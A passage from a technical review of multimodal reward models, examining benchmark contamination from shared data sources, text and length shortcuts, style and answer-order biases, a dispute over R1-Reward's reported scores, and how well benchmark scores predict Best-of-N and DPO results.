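| RLAIF-V (83,000) | 77.9% (+1.6) | 71.9% (−7.2) | 72.4% (−4.1) |
| VLFeedback (317,000) | 63.4% (−14.5) | 74.9% (−4.2) | 81.8% (+1.2) |
| MMPR v1.2 (337,000) | 70.9% (−6.8) | 64.4% (−14.4) | 73.5% (−7.7) |

Only three of the twelve differences are positive, and each is on a benchmark that draws on the training data. (VLFeedback is linked to MM-RLHF-RewardBench because it supplied some of the MM-RLHF prompts.) Two of the three gains are small enough to be chance. VLFeedback is a partial exception to the pattern, since training on it gave poor results on VL-RewardBench even though it supplied some of that benchmark's pairs. However, those pairs were only in the small general category.

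The strongest evidence comes from comparing the models trained on MM-RLHF and RLAIF-V. The RLAIF-V model leads by 26.7 points on VL-RewardBench, while the MM-RLHF model leads by 22.3 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. If one dataset were better overall, its model should lead on both. Dataset size doesn't explain the reversal either, since neither benchmark score changed by more than 0.6 points when Zhang and colleagues increased their own data from 50,000 to 83,000 pairs. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the two models score 73.9% and 74.1%, so a leaderboard that showed only the average would hide these differences.

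Interpreting these gaps requires knowing whether Zhang and colleagues removed the benchmark pairs before training. They mention removing overlapping samples only for their final set of 929,000 pairs, and don't say whether they did the same for the models trained on single public datasets. The published sizes don't settle the question, because RLAIF-V has 83,132 pairs with the 326 shared ones and 82,806 without them, and both round to 83,000.

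If the audit found every shared pair, duplicates alone can't explain the RLAIF-V model's lead on VL-RewardBench, because the model is also more accurate on the clean pairs. Even if it got all 326 shared pairs right, it would need about 645 of the 921 clean pairs, or 70%, to reach its overall accuracy of 77.9%. The MM-RLHF model got only about 638 pairs right in the whole benchmark, so its accuracy on the clean pairs is at most 69%.

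No such limit is possible for MM-RLHF-RewardBench, because the whole benchmark comes from MM-RLHF. The 94.7% could be an ordinary in-distribution result if Zhang and colleagues removed the benchmark's prompts from the training data, or partly a score on training examples if they didn't.

### Adding sources to a larger training set

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding public datasets to a larger mixture, which started with 470,000 pairs of their own. For one model they added five public datasets as published. For the others they first corrected and filtered the public data, as the previous section described, and added it in two rounds.

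| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM pairs only | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| With all five public datasets, unfiltered | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| With filtered RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| With filtered WildVision and MM-RLHF as well | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

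Adding RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback to the training data raised the VL-RewardBench score by 3.0 points. Adding WildVision and MM-RLHF raised the MM-RLHF-RewardBench score by 7.0 points. The score on Multimodal RewardBench, which draws on none of these datasets, barely changed in either case.

Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples from the final set, so these gains are better evidence of source overlap than the single-dataset results, but they are also smaller. The 7.0 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench amount to 12 pairs, and both gains are close to the margin of error for two independent models. Each round also refiltered the existing data, so the added datasets weren't the only change.

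Training on the unfiltered mixture lowered the score on Multimodal RewardBench by 5.1 points and on VL-RewardBench by 1.2, but raised it on MM-RLHF-RewardBench by 8.2. A developer who tested only on MM-RLHF-RewardBench would have concluded that the unfiltered data made the model better. The paper doesn't report whether the mixture still contained that benchmark's prompts.

### Gains over untrained models

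Testing the same vision-language model before and after training is one way to control for a benchmark's difficulty. *BaseReward* reports such a test for a generative judge that only names the better answer. Training on the R1-Reward data, which includes MM-RLHF and VLFeedback, raised the judge's accuracy by 12.5 points on Multimodal RewardBench and by 20.0 points on VL-RewardBench (macro average).

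The gains on VL-RewardBench differ by category:

| Category | Origin of the benchmark pairs | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | VLFeedback, WildVision | 44.2% | 77.1% | +32.9 |
| Hallucination | POVID, RLAIF-V, RLHF-V | 58.3% | 77.2% | +18.9 |
| Reasoning | New solutions to test questions | 56.8% | 65.1% | +8.3 |

Scores improved least on the reasoning pairs, which come from no public preference dataset. Shared sources would produce this pattern, but so could the benchmark's filter, which was not applied to the reasoning pairs. Any training that makes a model behave less like the four models used for filtering should help most on the filtered pairs.

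Yang and colleagues make a similar comparison for Molmo2-4B on six benchmarks. They trained their reward model on 436,000 examples and a second version, with the same design, on a subset of 73,000, so readers can see when the gains appear.

| Benchmark | Untrained model as judge | Trained on 73,000 examples | Trained on 436,000 examples | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 59.6% | 62.1% | 82.2% | +22.6 |
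| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 73.5% | 88.8% | 92.4% | +18.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.8% | 73.8% | 73.2% | +11.4 |
| VideoRewardBench | 58.2% | 64.3% | 66.3% | +8.1 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 43.2% | 47.1% | 50.7% | +7.5 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 61.7% | 52.5% | 62.5% | +0.8 |

The two largest gains are on the benchmarks that share sources with the training data, and the smallest is on MR²Bench-Image, which has its own source of prompts. The total gains mix several effects, so this pattern alone doesn't show that most of the improvement comes from familiarity with the sources.

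Part of each gain could come from a change in judging procedure, because the untrained model compared answers in pairs and wrote a verdict, while the trained model gave each answer a number. MR²Bench-Image and MR²Bench-Video use best-of-4 accuracy, so a point on either isn't equivalent to a point of pairwise accuracy. The 0.8-point gain on MR²Bench-Image amounts to only two prompts and has a margin of error of nearly nine points either way.

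Comparing the two trained versions avoids the first two problems, because the versions have the same design and each benchmark keeps its metric. With six times as much data, the VL-RewardBench score rose by 20.1 points, while the Multimodal RewardBench score fell slightly. If the smaller training set was a random sample of the larger one, it contained about a sixth as many benchmark pairs. One would expect this difference in scores if the additional data included many VL-RewardBench pairs. Yang and colleagues don't mention removing any such pairs, and the model trained on each example three times.

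However, the larger training set also raised the MR²Bench-Image score by 10.0 points, so the extra data somewhat improved performance on unfamiliar material. VL-RewardBench scores are also unusually sensitive to details of training. When Yang and colleagues varied the loss and the final layers on the smaller set, the scores ranged from 55.9% to 69.1%. This variation is too small to explain the 82.2% score, but it makes the size of the increase uncertain.

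VL-RewardBench scores by category would help show how much training on the benchmark's source raises the score, but the published category results cover only MR²Bench-Image and the video benchmarks. If the Molmo2 model only matched DT2IT-MRM's 91.3% on hallucination and 76.7% on reasoning, it would need about 79% on general questions to reach its macro average. DT2IT-MRM scored 63.0% on those questions after Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples.

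Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model based on Qwen3-VL-4B, which gained only 1.9 points on VL-RewardBench and 4.7 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. These gains are probably smaller than Molmo2's because the comparison table shows a model trained on less data. Its scores are nearly identical to those of the Qwen3-VL-4B version trained on 73,000 examples, and its gain on VL-RewardBench is close to the 2.5 points that Molmo2 gained from the same amount of data.

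### Evidence that shared sources matter less

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, tested the effect of a training source by leaving it out. They built a model that judges generated videos and can request extra frames before deciding, and trained it on three datasets of human preferences. One was the training part of MJ-Bench-Video, which is randomly split into training and test parts. They used the test part as a benchmark.

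When Wang, Liu and colleagues left MJ-Bench-Video out of training, accuracy on its test set fell from 75.6% to 75.1%, not counting ties. Accuracy on two other video benchmarks changed by no more than 0.1 points. They conclude that the model learned general principles of video quality. The result shows that training on a benchmark's source can have almost no effect on the score.

The rest of the training data may explain the small effect of training on MJ-Bench-Video. The other two video datasets were also labelled for match with the prompt, visual quality and smoothness of motion, so the judge could learn nearly the same standard without MJ-Bench-Video. A source should matter more when its annotators follow conventions found nowhere else in the training data. MJ-Bench-Video's small share of the training data, about 4%, seems a weaker explanation, because MM-RLHF also supplied only about 4%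 of the prompts for the Molmo2 reward model.

The result also doesn't prove that the model shares no sources with its benchmarks. Most of its training data came from VideoGen-Reward, and one of its other benchmarks is VideoGen-RewardBench. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution test because the benchmark's videos come from a separate collection and different video generators. That rules out shared videos, but the same research team introduced both datasets and used nearly the same three criteria for rating videos. The model may therefore still benefit from having learned that team's standard.

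Scores on VL-RewardBench can also rise without more data from the benchmark's sources. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) first trained a judge on a large set of text-only preferences, keeping its image encoder frozen. They then trained it on a smaller set of multimodal preferences, first with captions in place of the images and then with the images. They report an increase from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2% to 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, without any additional multimodal labels.

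The gain on VL-RewardBench was about twice the gain on Multimodal RewardBench, even though the additional preferences contained no images. The Molmo2 reward model's total gains have the same ratio, 22.6 to 11.4. VL-RewardBench may be more sensitive to better judgement, or to any change that moves a model away from the errors the benchmark's filter selected, so a larger gain on it is weak evidence of familiarity by itself. The result of increasing the examples from 73,000 to 436,000 is harder to explain this way, because the score on Multimodal RewardBench didn't rise at all.

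### Separating familiarity from skill

Training on a benchmark's source can also teach a real skill. RLAIF-V contains answers compared by how faithful they are to the image, which is what the largest category in VL-RewardBench tests. Removing RLAIF-V from training could therefore make a model worse at judging answers.

The contrast between RLAIF-V and MM-RLHF can't rule this out. The two datasets cover different tasks, so each might teach the skills that its matching benchmark tests. The before-and-after comparisons have the same problem, because the benchmarks differ in subject matter as well as source.

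The audit by Li, Fan and colleagues comes closer, since it compares pairs within one benchmark. But the overlapping pairs are probably all about hallucination, while more than half of the clean subset is general and reasoning questions. A fairer comparison would compare the RLAIF-V pairs with only the other hallucination pairs. The paper gives the hallucination scores needed for this for the scoring layers, but not for the fully fine-tuned model. That model is the only one of the three whose gain needs explaining.

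If the remaining data teaches the same skill, leaving a source out of training can show whether familiarity with that source raised the score. A large drop on the omitted source alone would suggest that it did. When Wang, Liu and colleagues left out MJ-Bench-Video, the score on it fell by half a point, which suggests that familiarity with it mattered little for their model. This is weak evidence about RLAIF-V or MM-RLHF, which contain other kinds of judgement.

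For VL-RewardBench, one could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on RLAIF-V and the other on an equal number of pairs from RLHF-V, after removing every benchmark image from both sets. Each copy would then judge the benchmark's hallucination pairs from both sources. If training on either dataset mainly teaches a model to notice invented objects, both copies should improve on both sets of pairs. If each copy improves mostly on pairs from its own source, the cause must be specific to that source, such as its labelling habits or the style of its answers.

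## Can a reward model score well without judging the answer against the image?

A reward model can score well without checking the image if some other feature of the answers predicts which one the annotators preferred. Length is the simplest example. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Ignoring ties, a model that learned from POVID to always pick the shorter answer would score about 68% on a benchmark made of POVID pairs, 40% on one made of VLFeedback pairs and 32% on one made of RLHF-V pairs, where guessing would score about 50% on each.

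Most models that use a shortcut also have some real skill. Suppose a model follows a cue on a share $f$ of pairs and judges the rest properly, with accuracy $a$. If the cue points to the chosen answer in a share $q$ of pairs, the model's score is

$$fq + (1-f)a.$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $a = 0.7$, the model scores 82.5% where the cue is right 95% of the time, 60% where it is right half the time, and 50% where it is right 30% of the time, even though its ability to judge images is the same in all three cases.

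### Reward models tested on other datasets

Li, Wen and colleagues measured how much reward models depend on such cues. They trained one discriminative reward model on each of the three datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three. The training and test sets shared no images. All the models started from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
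|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% on their own source and 68.1% on the others. The POVID model was perfect on POVID and no better than guessing on RLHF-V, although both datasets are meant to train a model to detect false statements about an image.

Training set size explains little of this. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training prompts, far more than the other two, but a model trained on 3,000 of them averaged 78.8% on the other datasets, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on the full set.

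Li, Wen and colleagues ran controls with the images removed from training, testing or both. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

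The text of the answers was almost enough to predict the labels. A model that received no images in this training or in the test lost only 1.2 points on average, while reward models trained with images lost 2.8 points when tested without them.

This doesn't prove that the models ignore images, since a model could use both the image and the text and score well with either alone. Some text cues are also legitimate, because a judge should notice without the image when an answer is incoherent, off-topic or wrong about general knowledge. But POVID's rejected answers contain errors about the image, which a text-only model cannot check, so an accuracy of 99.5% on them most likely comes from traces of the editing.

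Answer length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy, because the best length rule would reach about 68% on POVID. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the chosen answer was the longer one as often as the rejected answer was, these models lost only a little accuracy. In individual POVID pairs, they found that the injected errors often add descriptive details the question didn't ask for. A model can learn to penalize such details whether or not they are true. When they slightly reworded both answers in one example, the models with and without images both failed to rank the correct answer higher.

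### Accuracy where the text cues fail

Li, Wen and colleagues tested how much the models with images depended on text cues. They used each text-only model to split the pairs of an unfamiliar dataset into those it judged correctly and those it got wrong, then compared the accuracy of the corresponding model with images on the two groups. The gap, which they call shortcut-failure degradation, averaged 39.5 points over the six combinations of training and test dataset, and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

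If the model with images judged independently of the text-only model, the gap would be near zero. The measured gaps are too large for that, but shortcuts probably don't explain all of the 39.5 points. The text-only model is more likely to get a pair wrong when the pair is mislabeled or hard for any judge, so even a model that used no shortcuts would do worse on the pairs the text-only model got wrong.

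The result matters for reward models trained on the datasets behind VL-RewardBench, because deleting shared pairs does not remove such cues. R1-Reward is one of these models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues list POVID, RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and WildVision among its sources, a fuller account of its training data than *BaseReward* gives. It is unknown how much the cues add to a VL-RewardBench score, because Li, Wen and colleagues tested on ordinary held-out pairs, and the benchmark's filter may have changed how often the cues work.

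One experiment suggests that a model can be trained on edited answers without learning to detect editing. Li, Fan and colleagues edited captions written by a vision-language model, either introducing an error or keeping the caption true. Their scoring layers, trained on altered captions, scored the original above the false version at least 93% of the time. Against the true version, the layer on the two-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 51.2% of the time, as one would expect if it responded to the error and not to the editing. The layer on the eight-billion-parameter model scored the original higher only 29.1% of the time, so something about the true rewordings raised its scores.

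### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They train two copies of the model side by side, one with images and one without, and use the text-only copy to decide how much each training pair should count. If $L$ is the loss of the copy with images on a pair and $L_t$ the loss of the text-only copy, the pair's weight is

$$\frac{L_t}{L + L_t}.$$

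Suppose $L = 0.5$. If the text-only copy has a low loss on the pair, with $L_t = 0.05$, the weight is 0.09. If it misjudges the pair, with $L_t = 2.0$, the weight is 0.80. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that can't be judged from the text alone. Developers discard the text-only copy after training, so running the reward model takes no more compute than before.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation shrank in all six combinations. The reweighted models also beat the standard ones in all nine comparisons of Best-of-64 selection on three other tests, with GPT-4o grading the selected answers. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy on the training source would have rejected the better method.

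The remedy still leaves a gap of nearly 12 points between familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and its gains were smaller for models with two and four billion parameters (6.4 and 6.8 points). Training also requires a second copy of the model. The weights only partly separate pairs that need the image from pairs with wrong labels. If a wrong label gives both copies a loss of 2.0, the pair's weight is 0.5, more than five times that of the easy pair above. The method also reduces only the shortcuts that the second copy can learn. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest replacing that copy with an image-only or background-only one to reduce other shortcuts, but they did not test this.

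### Length and the safety score

The safety part of Multimodal RewardBench shows how much answer length can distort a published score. Its released version contains only the 508 social-bias pairs described earlier, in which the better answer is always "unclear". Li, Fan and colleagues used the same recipe to train scoring layers on altered captions for four sizes of Qwen3-VL, but used more pairs for the two- and eight-billion-parameter models. The last column below is calculated from their category scores.

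| Model size (parameters) | Safety/bias (508 pairs) | Overall (4,711) | Without safety/bias (4,203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 99.8% | 70.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 billion | 95.1% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| 8 billion | 18.7% | 65.9% | 71.6% |
| 32 billion | 74.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

On the other 4,203 pairs, accuracy rises steadily with model size. The safety pairs hide this, and they put the eight-billion-parameter model last overall.

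Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the swings to answer length. They trained eight more scoring layers at each of two model sizes, using different random seeds, and compared the scores with answer length. At two billion parameters the correlation was −0.57, so shorter answers tended to get higher scores, and accuracy on the safety pairs averaged 96.7%. At eight billion the correlation was +0.44 and accuracy averaged 56.9%. Variation between seeds was only about a point, so it can't explain the difference.

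The training data didn't strongly reward either preference. About two thirds of the altered captions are exactly as long as the originals, and over the whole set they are about 5% shorter. However, the loss takes pairs in groups of $B = 8$ and compares every original with every altered caption in the group, so seven eighths of the comparisons involve captions of different images, whose lengths differ for unrelated reasons.

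The equation for the scoring layer's weights in an earlier section shows what follows. Let $v$ be the direction in which the model's internal representation encodes length, and suppose that altering a caption leaves its length unchanged. A caption and its own copy then contribute nothing to the weight on length, which becomes

$$v^\top w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)\mathbb{E}_{\times}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top}d)\; v^\top d\big].$$

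The average $\mathbb{E}_{\times}$ covers only comparisons between different images. It weights each difference in length, $v^\top d$, by the probability that the layer misorders that comparison. This average need not be zero, and its sign can change with the underlying model. Matching lengths within each pair is therefore not enough to prevent a length preference.

A score on these 508 pairs is weak evidence about safety. The two-billion-parameter layer reached 99.8% after training on captions with altered colours, numbers and positions, which have nothing to do with social bias. GPT-5.2 also reached 99.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests for *DT2IT-MRM*. It may have recognised that the pictures don't reveal whether someone is rich or poor, but a preference for short answers could produce the same score.

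### Recognising the topic or the writer

A reward model can also use the image without judging the answer. Li, Fan and colleagues fully fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model to rank an image's caption above the caption of a different image. The model reached 99% accuracy on this task but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, where the same model without this training scored 56.3%. The 0.4-point difference is well within sampling error, so the training had no measurable benefit. A model that learned from altered captions of the same image scored 58.2% on the benchmark.

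Ranking captions of different images requires only a match of topic. In a simplified model by Li, Fan and colleagues, a caption has a topic $t$ and is either accurate or not, which $c$ records. Let $p_x(t)$ be how often topic $t$ occurs in captions of image $x$, $p(t)$ how often it occurs in all captions, and $b(c)$ the share of captions with accuracy $c$, which is the same for every topic. The best possible score for this task is, up to a constant,

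$$\log\frac{p_x(t)\,b(c)}{p(t)\,b(c)} = \log\frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)}.$$

The accuracy term cancels, so a correct and an incorrect caption about horses get the same score for a picture of horses. If the rejected caption is instead a copy of the original with its accuracy reversed, and a share $\eta$ of the originals is accurate, the best scoring function scores the accurate version higher by $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is 2.2 when 90% of the originals are accurate.

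The same happened with generated images. Scoring layers trained to reject an image made from an unrelated prompt were 93% to 100% accurate on that task, but they agreed with the annotators on only 52.7% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, slightly below the 53.2% from always choosing the more common label. Training on images whose prompts differed in one planted detail raised agreement to 56.0%, even though accuracy on the training task was lower.

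A reward model can also score well by recognising which model wrote an answer. If the strongest model's answers win 75% of their comparisons, a judge that recognises that model's style and always picks its answer is right on 75% of them. Zhang and colleagues complain for this reason that MM-RLHF teaches the style of stronger models. They make a related complaint about the training data for Zang and colleagues' reward model, in which a single model wrote the rejected answers for some kinds of question.

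Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid this in their own data by having one model write all the candidates for a prompt. If all the candidates are good, the same model writes a worse answer from an image with added noise, which keeps the style the same. If all are bad, a commercial model picked at random from several writes the better answer. The two answers then have different writers, but the good answers don't all come from the same one. Zhang and colleagues did not compare this procedure with an otherwise identical one that mixes writers, so their higher benchmark scores can't be credited to it alone. Better support for the procedure comes from Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the leading judges score lower on same-model pairs, though those pairs may also be closer in quality.

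In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured style cues more directly, using text-only reward models. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while otherwise changing them as little as possible. They collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's preferences.

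They then examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork data, which the reward models had trained on. When only one of two answers used technical jargon, annotators had chosen it slightly more often than not (54.4% of the time), yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. A preference for a style is a fault only where people don't share it, and people did tend to share the preference for lists. Annotators chose the list-like answer 65.5% of the time, and people in the controlled test also tended to prefer it, so disagreement was only about 15%.

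Further training on pairs that penalised the unwanted features reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but RewardBench scores stayed about the same. A benchmark score may therefore not reflect a style bias or a reduction in it.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used votes on Arena to build a test of this bias from pairs where style points to the wrong answer. Five text-only reward models scored between 20.3% and 50.7% on it, with an average of 32.8%. The researchers then edited each model's scoring layer, removing part of its weight along directions associated with features such as length and confidence. This raised the average by 18 points to about 51%, which is only about the level of guessing on these pairs. Reducing the bias did not by itself enable the models to judge which answer was better.

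### Answer order and the dispute over R1-Reward

A judge that writes out its reasons can still take shortcuts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found during the training of R1-Reward that the model sometimes argued for the second answer and then gave "1" as its verdict. Their reinforcement learning had rewarded only the verdict, so the model had no incentive to make the two agree. They added a second model to check for agreement and set the reward to

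$$\text{result} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{consistency}) + 0.5 \times \text{format},$$

where each term is 1 or 0. A correct, well-formatted verdict earns 2.0 if it follows from the analysis and 1.5 if it doesn't. The check compares the verdict with the written analysis, not the analysis with the image, so a consistent argument based on a misread picture earns full reward whenever the verdict is right.

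R1-Reward is also the model whose original evaluation, according to Zhang and colleagues, always showed the chosen answer first. Their re-run of the released model gave much lower scores on all three main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reported by Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Re-run for *DT2IT-MRM* |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, macro average | 71.4% | 46.6% |
| VL-RewardBench, general | 63.8% | 43.1% |
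| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 85.7% | 57.5% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 64.8% | 39.1% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 82.2% | 53.0% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, coding | 79.6% | 27.5% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6% | 47.6% |

Zhang and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since their own reward model competes with R1-Reward. The *R1-Reward* paper describes balancing the order of answers in the training data but not in the evaluation, so it doesn't settle the matter. The code offers some support for the charge but doesn't prove it. An example function in *Training Multimodal Reward Model Through Stable Reinforcement Learning*, from the developer's GitHub account, yfzhang114, puts an input named "chosen" first and one named "rejected" second. This function shows users how to run the model and is not the script behind the published scores.

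Answer order alone is unlikely to explain R1-Reward's whole drop from 82.2% to 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. If it did, and the re-run used each order equally often, accuracy would be 82.2% with the chosen answer first and 23.8% with it second, which average to 53.0%. The model would then pick the first answer 82% of the time when that answer is better and 76% of the time when it is worse, so its choice would barely depend on which answer is better. That would be surprising after training on 200,000 pairs in balanced order.

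Unreadable replies probably explain part of R1-Reward's 27.5% accuracy on coding pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that the model often fell into repetitive loops and that many of its verdicts could not be extracted. A preference for the first answer can't explain a score this low, because the order was randomised and such a preference would pull accuracy towards 50%. If unreadable replies count as wrong and the readable ones are no better than guessing, 45% of the coding replies must have been unreadable. If the readable ones are better than guessing, the share is higher.

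The published usage example has a similar weakness. If the reply lacks a marked verdict, the code is supposed to use the last "1" or "2" in the text, but it actually uses the last such digit on the first line that contains one. An unfinished reply that began with a line about "Response 1" would therefore count as a vote for the first answer. If the original evaluation used the same rule and put the chosen answer first, some looping replies would have counted as correct verdicts.

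The original figures are also inconsistent. Weighted by category size, the three VL-RewardBench scores give an overall accuracy of 77.2%, but the paper reports 71.9%, which would fit if hallucination pairs made up about 35% of the benchmark instead of 60%. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Zhang, Lu and colleagues still report improvements of 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. *BaseReward* has a similar mismatch between its category scores and overall accuracy.

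Neither set of scores is a reliable measure of R1-Reward. Answer order may have raised the original scores, and the new ones reflect both poor judgement and unreadable replies. Testing the model with the answers in both orders, and counting unreadable replies separately, would show how much each factor contributes.

### The same model in different set-ups

Reported scores can also differ widely when no one suspects an error. On VL-RewardBench, *DT2IT-MRM* lists a macro average of 49.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Yang and colleagues measured 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues mark their own runs with an asterisk, and the lower figure has none, so they probably copied it from earlier work. Set-up differences like those described earlier could produce a gap this large.

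The choice of baseline changes how much a reward model appears to have learned. If its reported score of 71.4% is correct, R1-Reward, which started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained 21.9 points over the lower baseline (49.5%) but only 4.7 over the higher one (66.7%). The re-run result of 46.6% is below both baselines.

Discriminative models aren't affected by answer order and don't produce unreadable verdicts, but input format still affects them. Li, Fan and colleagues normally give their model the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply. When they put both in the user's message, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on the reasoning pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2 and by 5 to 9 points on the pairs whose answers contain only text.

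Copied results can also preserve mistakes. *R1-Reward* and *DT2IT-MRM* both list the judge LLaVA-Critic with VL-RewardBench category scores of 54.6%, 38.3% and 59.1% and a macro average of 44.0%, but those three scores average 50.7%.

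## Does a higher benchmark score mean better results in use?

A higher benchmark score is a good predictor of better results when the reward models differ greatly in strength and the benchmark resembles their intended use. When models score within a few points of each other, the scores often don't predict which one will be better at selecting outputs or training other models to produce them.

### Six judges and one exam

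Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether VL-RewardBench accuracy predicts success at Best-of-N selection. Two policies, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every MMMU-Pro question. Six generative judges then each chose one answer per question by comparing the answers in pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the gain from selection was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision.

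With only six judges, the correlation of 0.914 has a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.99. Results from the second policy add little independent evidence because they come from the same judges.

The judges also varied widely in strength. The 16 models in the launch tests had macro averages between 33.9% and 62.5%, and a correlation over a range like that mainly shows that very weak judges select badly and strong ones select well. Suppose that the correlation is $r$ over the full range, and that a developer chooses among models whose scores spread only a fraction $u$ as widely. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation among those models is

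$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.93$ and $u = 0.2$, it falls to 0.45. The benchmark would still help somewhat in choosing between models six points apart, but much less than you would expect from the published figure.

The selection test also shares a source with the benchmark, because MMMU-Pro supplied questions for VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which count for a third of the macro average. A judge that can answer such questions will do well on both, so the correlation may not extend to tasks without a single right answer, such as describing a photograph. All six judges were generative, so the correlation is not direct evidence about discriminative reward models.

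### Best-of-4 selection and preference training

Zhang and colleagues tested three discriminative reward models: their own DT2IT-MRM, Skywork-VL Reward, and a model from Zang and colleagues. Three policies each generated four answers to every question in three test sets (LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder and MM-Vet), and each reward model selected one of the four. The table shows the gain over the policy's ordinary score, averaged across the test sets.

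| Reward model | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro | Gain, InternVL2.5-8B | Gain, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Gain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5% | 77.0% | +10.3 | +11.2 | +5.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1% | 69.0% | +5.6 | +6.7 | +2.8 |
| Zang and colleagues' model | 65.8% | 70.0% | +1.8 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

DT2IT-MRM has the highest benchmark score and the largest gain in all nine combinations of policy and test set. Overall accuracy ranks the three models in the same order as their average gains, but the macro average swaps the lower two. With only three models, two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

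Selecting answers with a reward model can also lower scores. On MM-Vet, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.8 without selection, 56.8 with Zang and colleagues' model and 54.9 with Skywork. The reward models may have chosen badly, or the four answers, sampled at a high temperature for variety, may have been worse on average than Qwen's usual answer. Scoring a randomly chosen answer from each set of four would help distinguish these explanations.

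The same three reward models also labelled data for preference training. In this method, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy learns from preference pairs to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The reward model only decides which answer is which. Zhang and colleagues used a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so two of the test sets allow a comparison with Best-of-4:

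| Reward model | Best-of-4, LLaVA-in-the-Wild | Best-of-4, LLaVA-Wilder | DPO, LLaVA-in-the-Wild | DPO, LLaVA-Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 60.9 |
| Zang and colleagues' model | 75.6 | 64.5 | 82.5 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 79.4 | 73.1 | 80.6 | 63.1 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 86.6 | 75.0 | 84.6 | 73.3 |

Skywork is better at selecting responses, but Zang and colleagues' model produced the better policy on both test sets and on a third test, which measures hallucination. If this difference is real, no single benchmark score can rank the two models correctly for both uses. But it may not be real, because the policy's LLaVA-in-the-Wild score without any reward model differs by 4.1 points between the two experiments, while the scores after DPO with the two reward models differ by only 1.9 points. DT2IT-MRM's lead of about nine points on LLaVA-Wilder is harder to attribute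 to such variation.

DPO can improve a policy even when the labels carry no information. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter policy on pairs of its own answers and measured the share of its captions that mentioned an object absent from the image. That share fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a scoring layer picked the better and worse answers, and to 41.2% when the pairs were random. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on identifying the better answer. Random pairs would also have been a useful control in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although they couldn't explain the differences between its three reward models.

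### Reinforcement learning with the Molmo2 reward model

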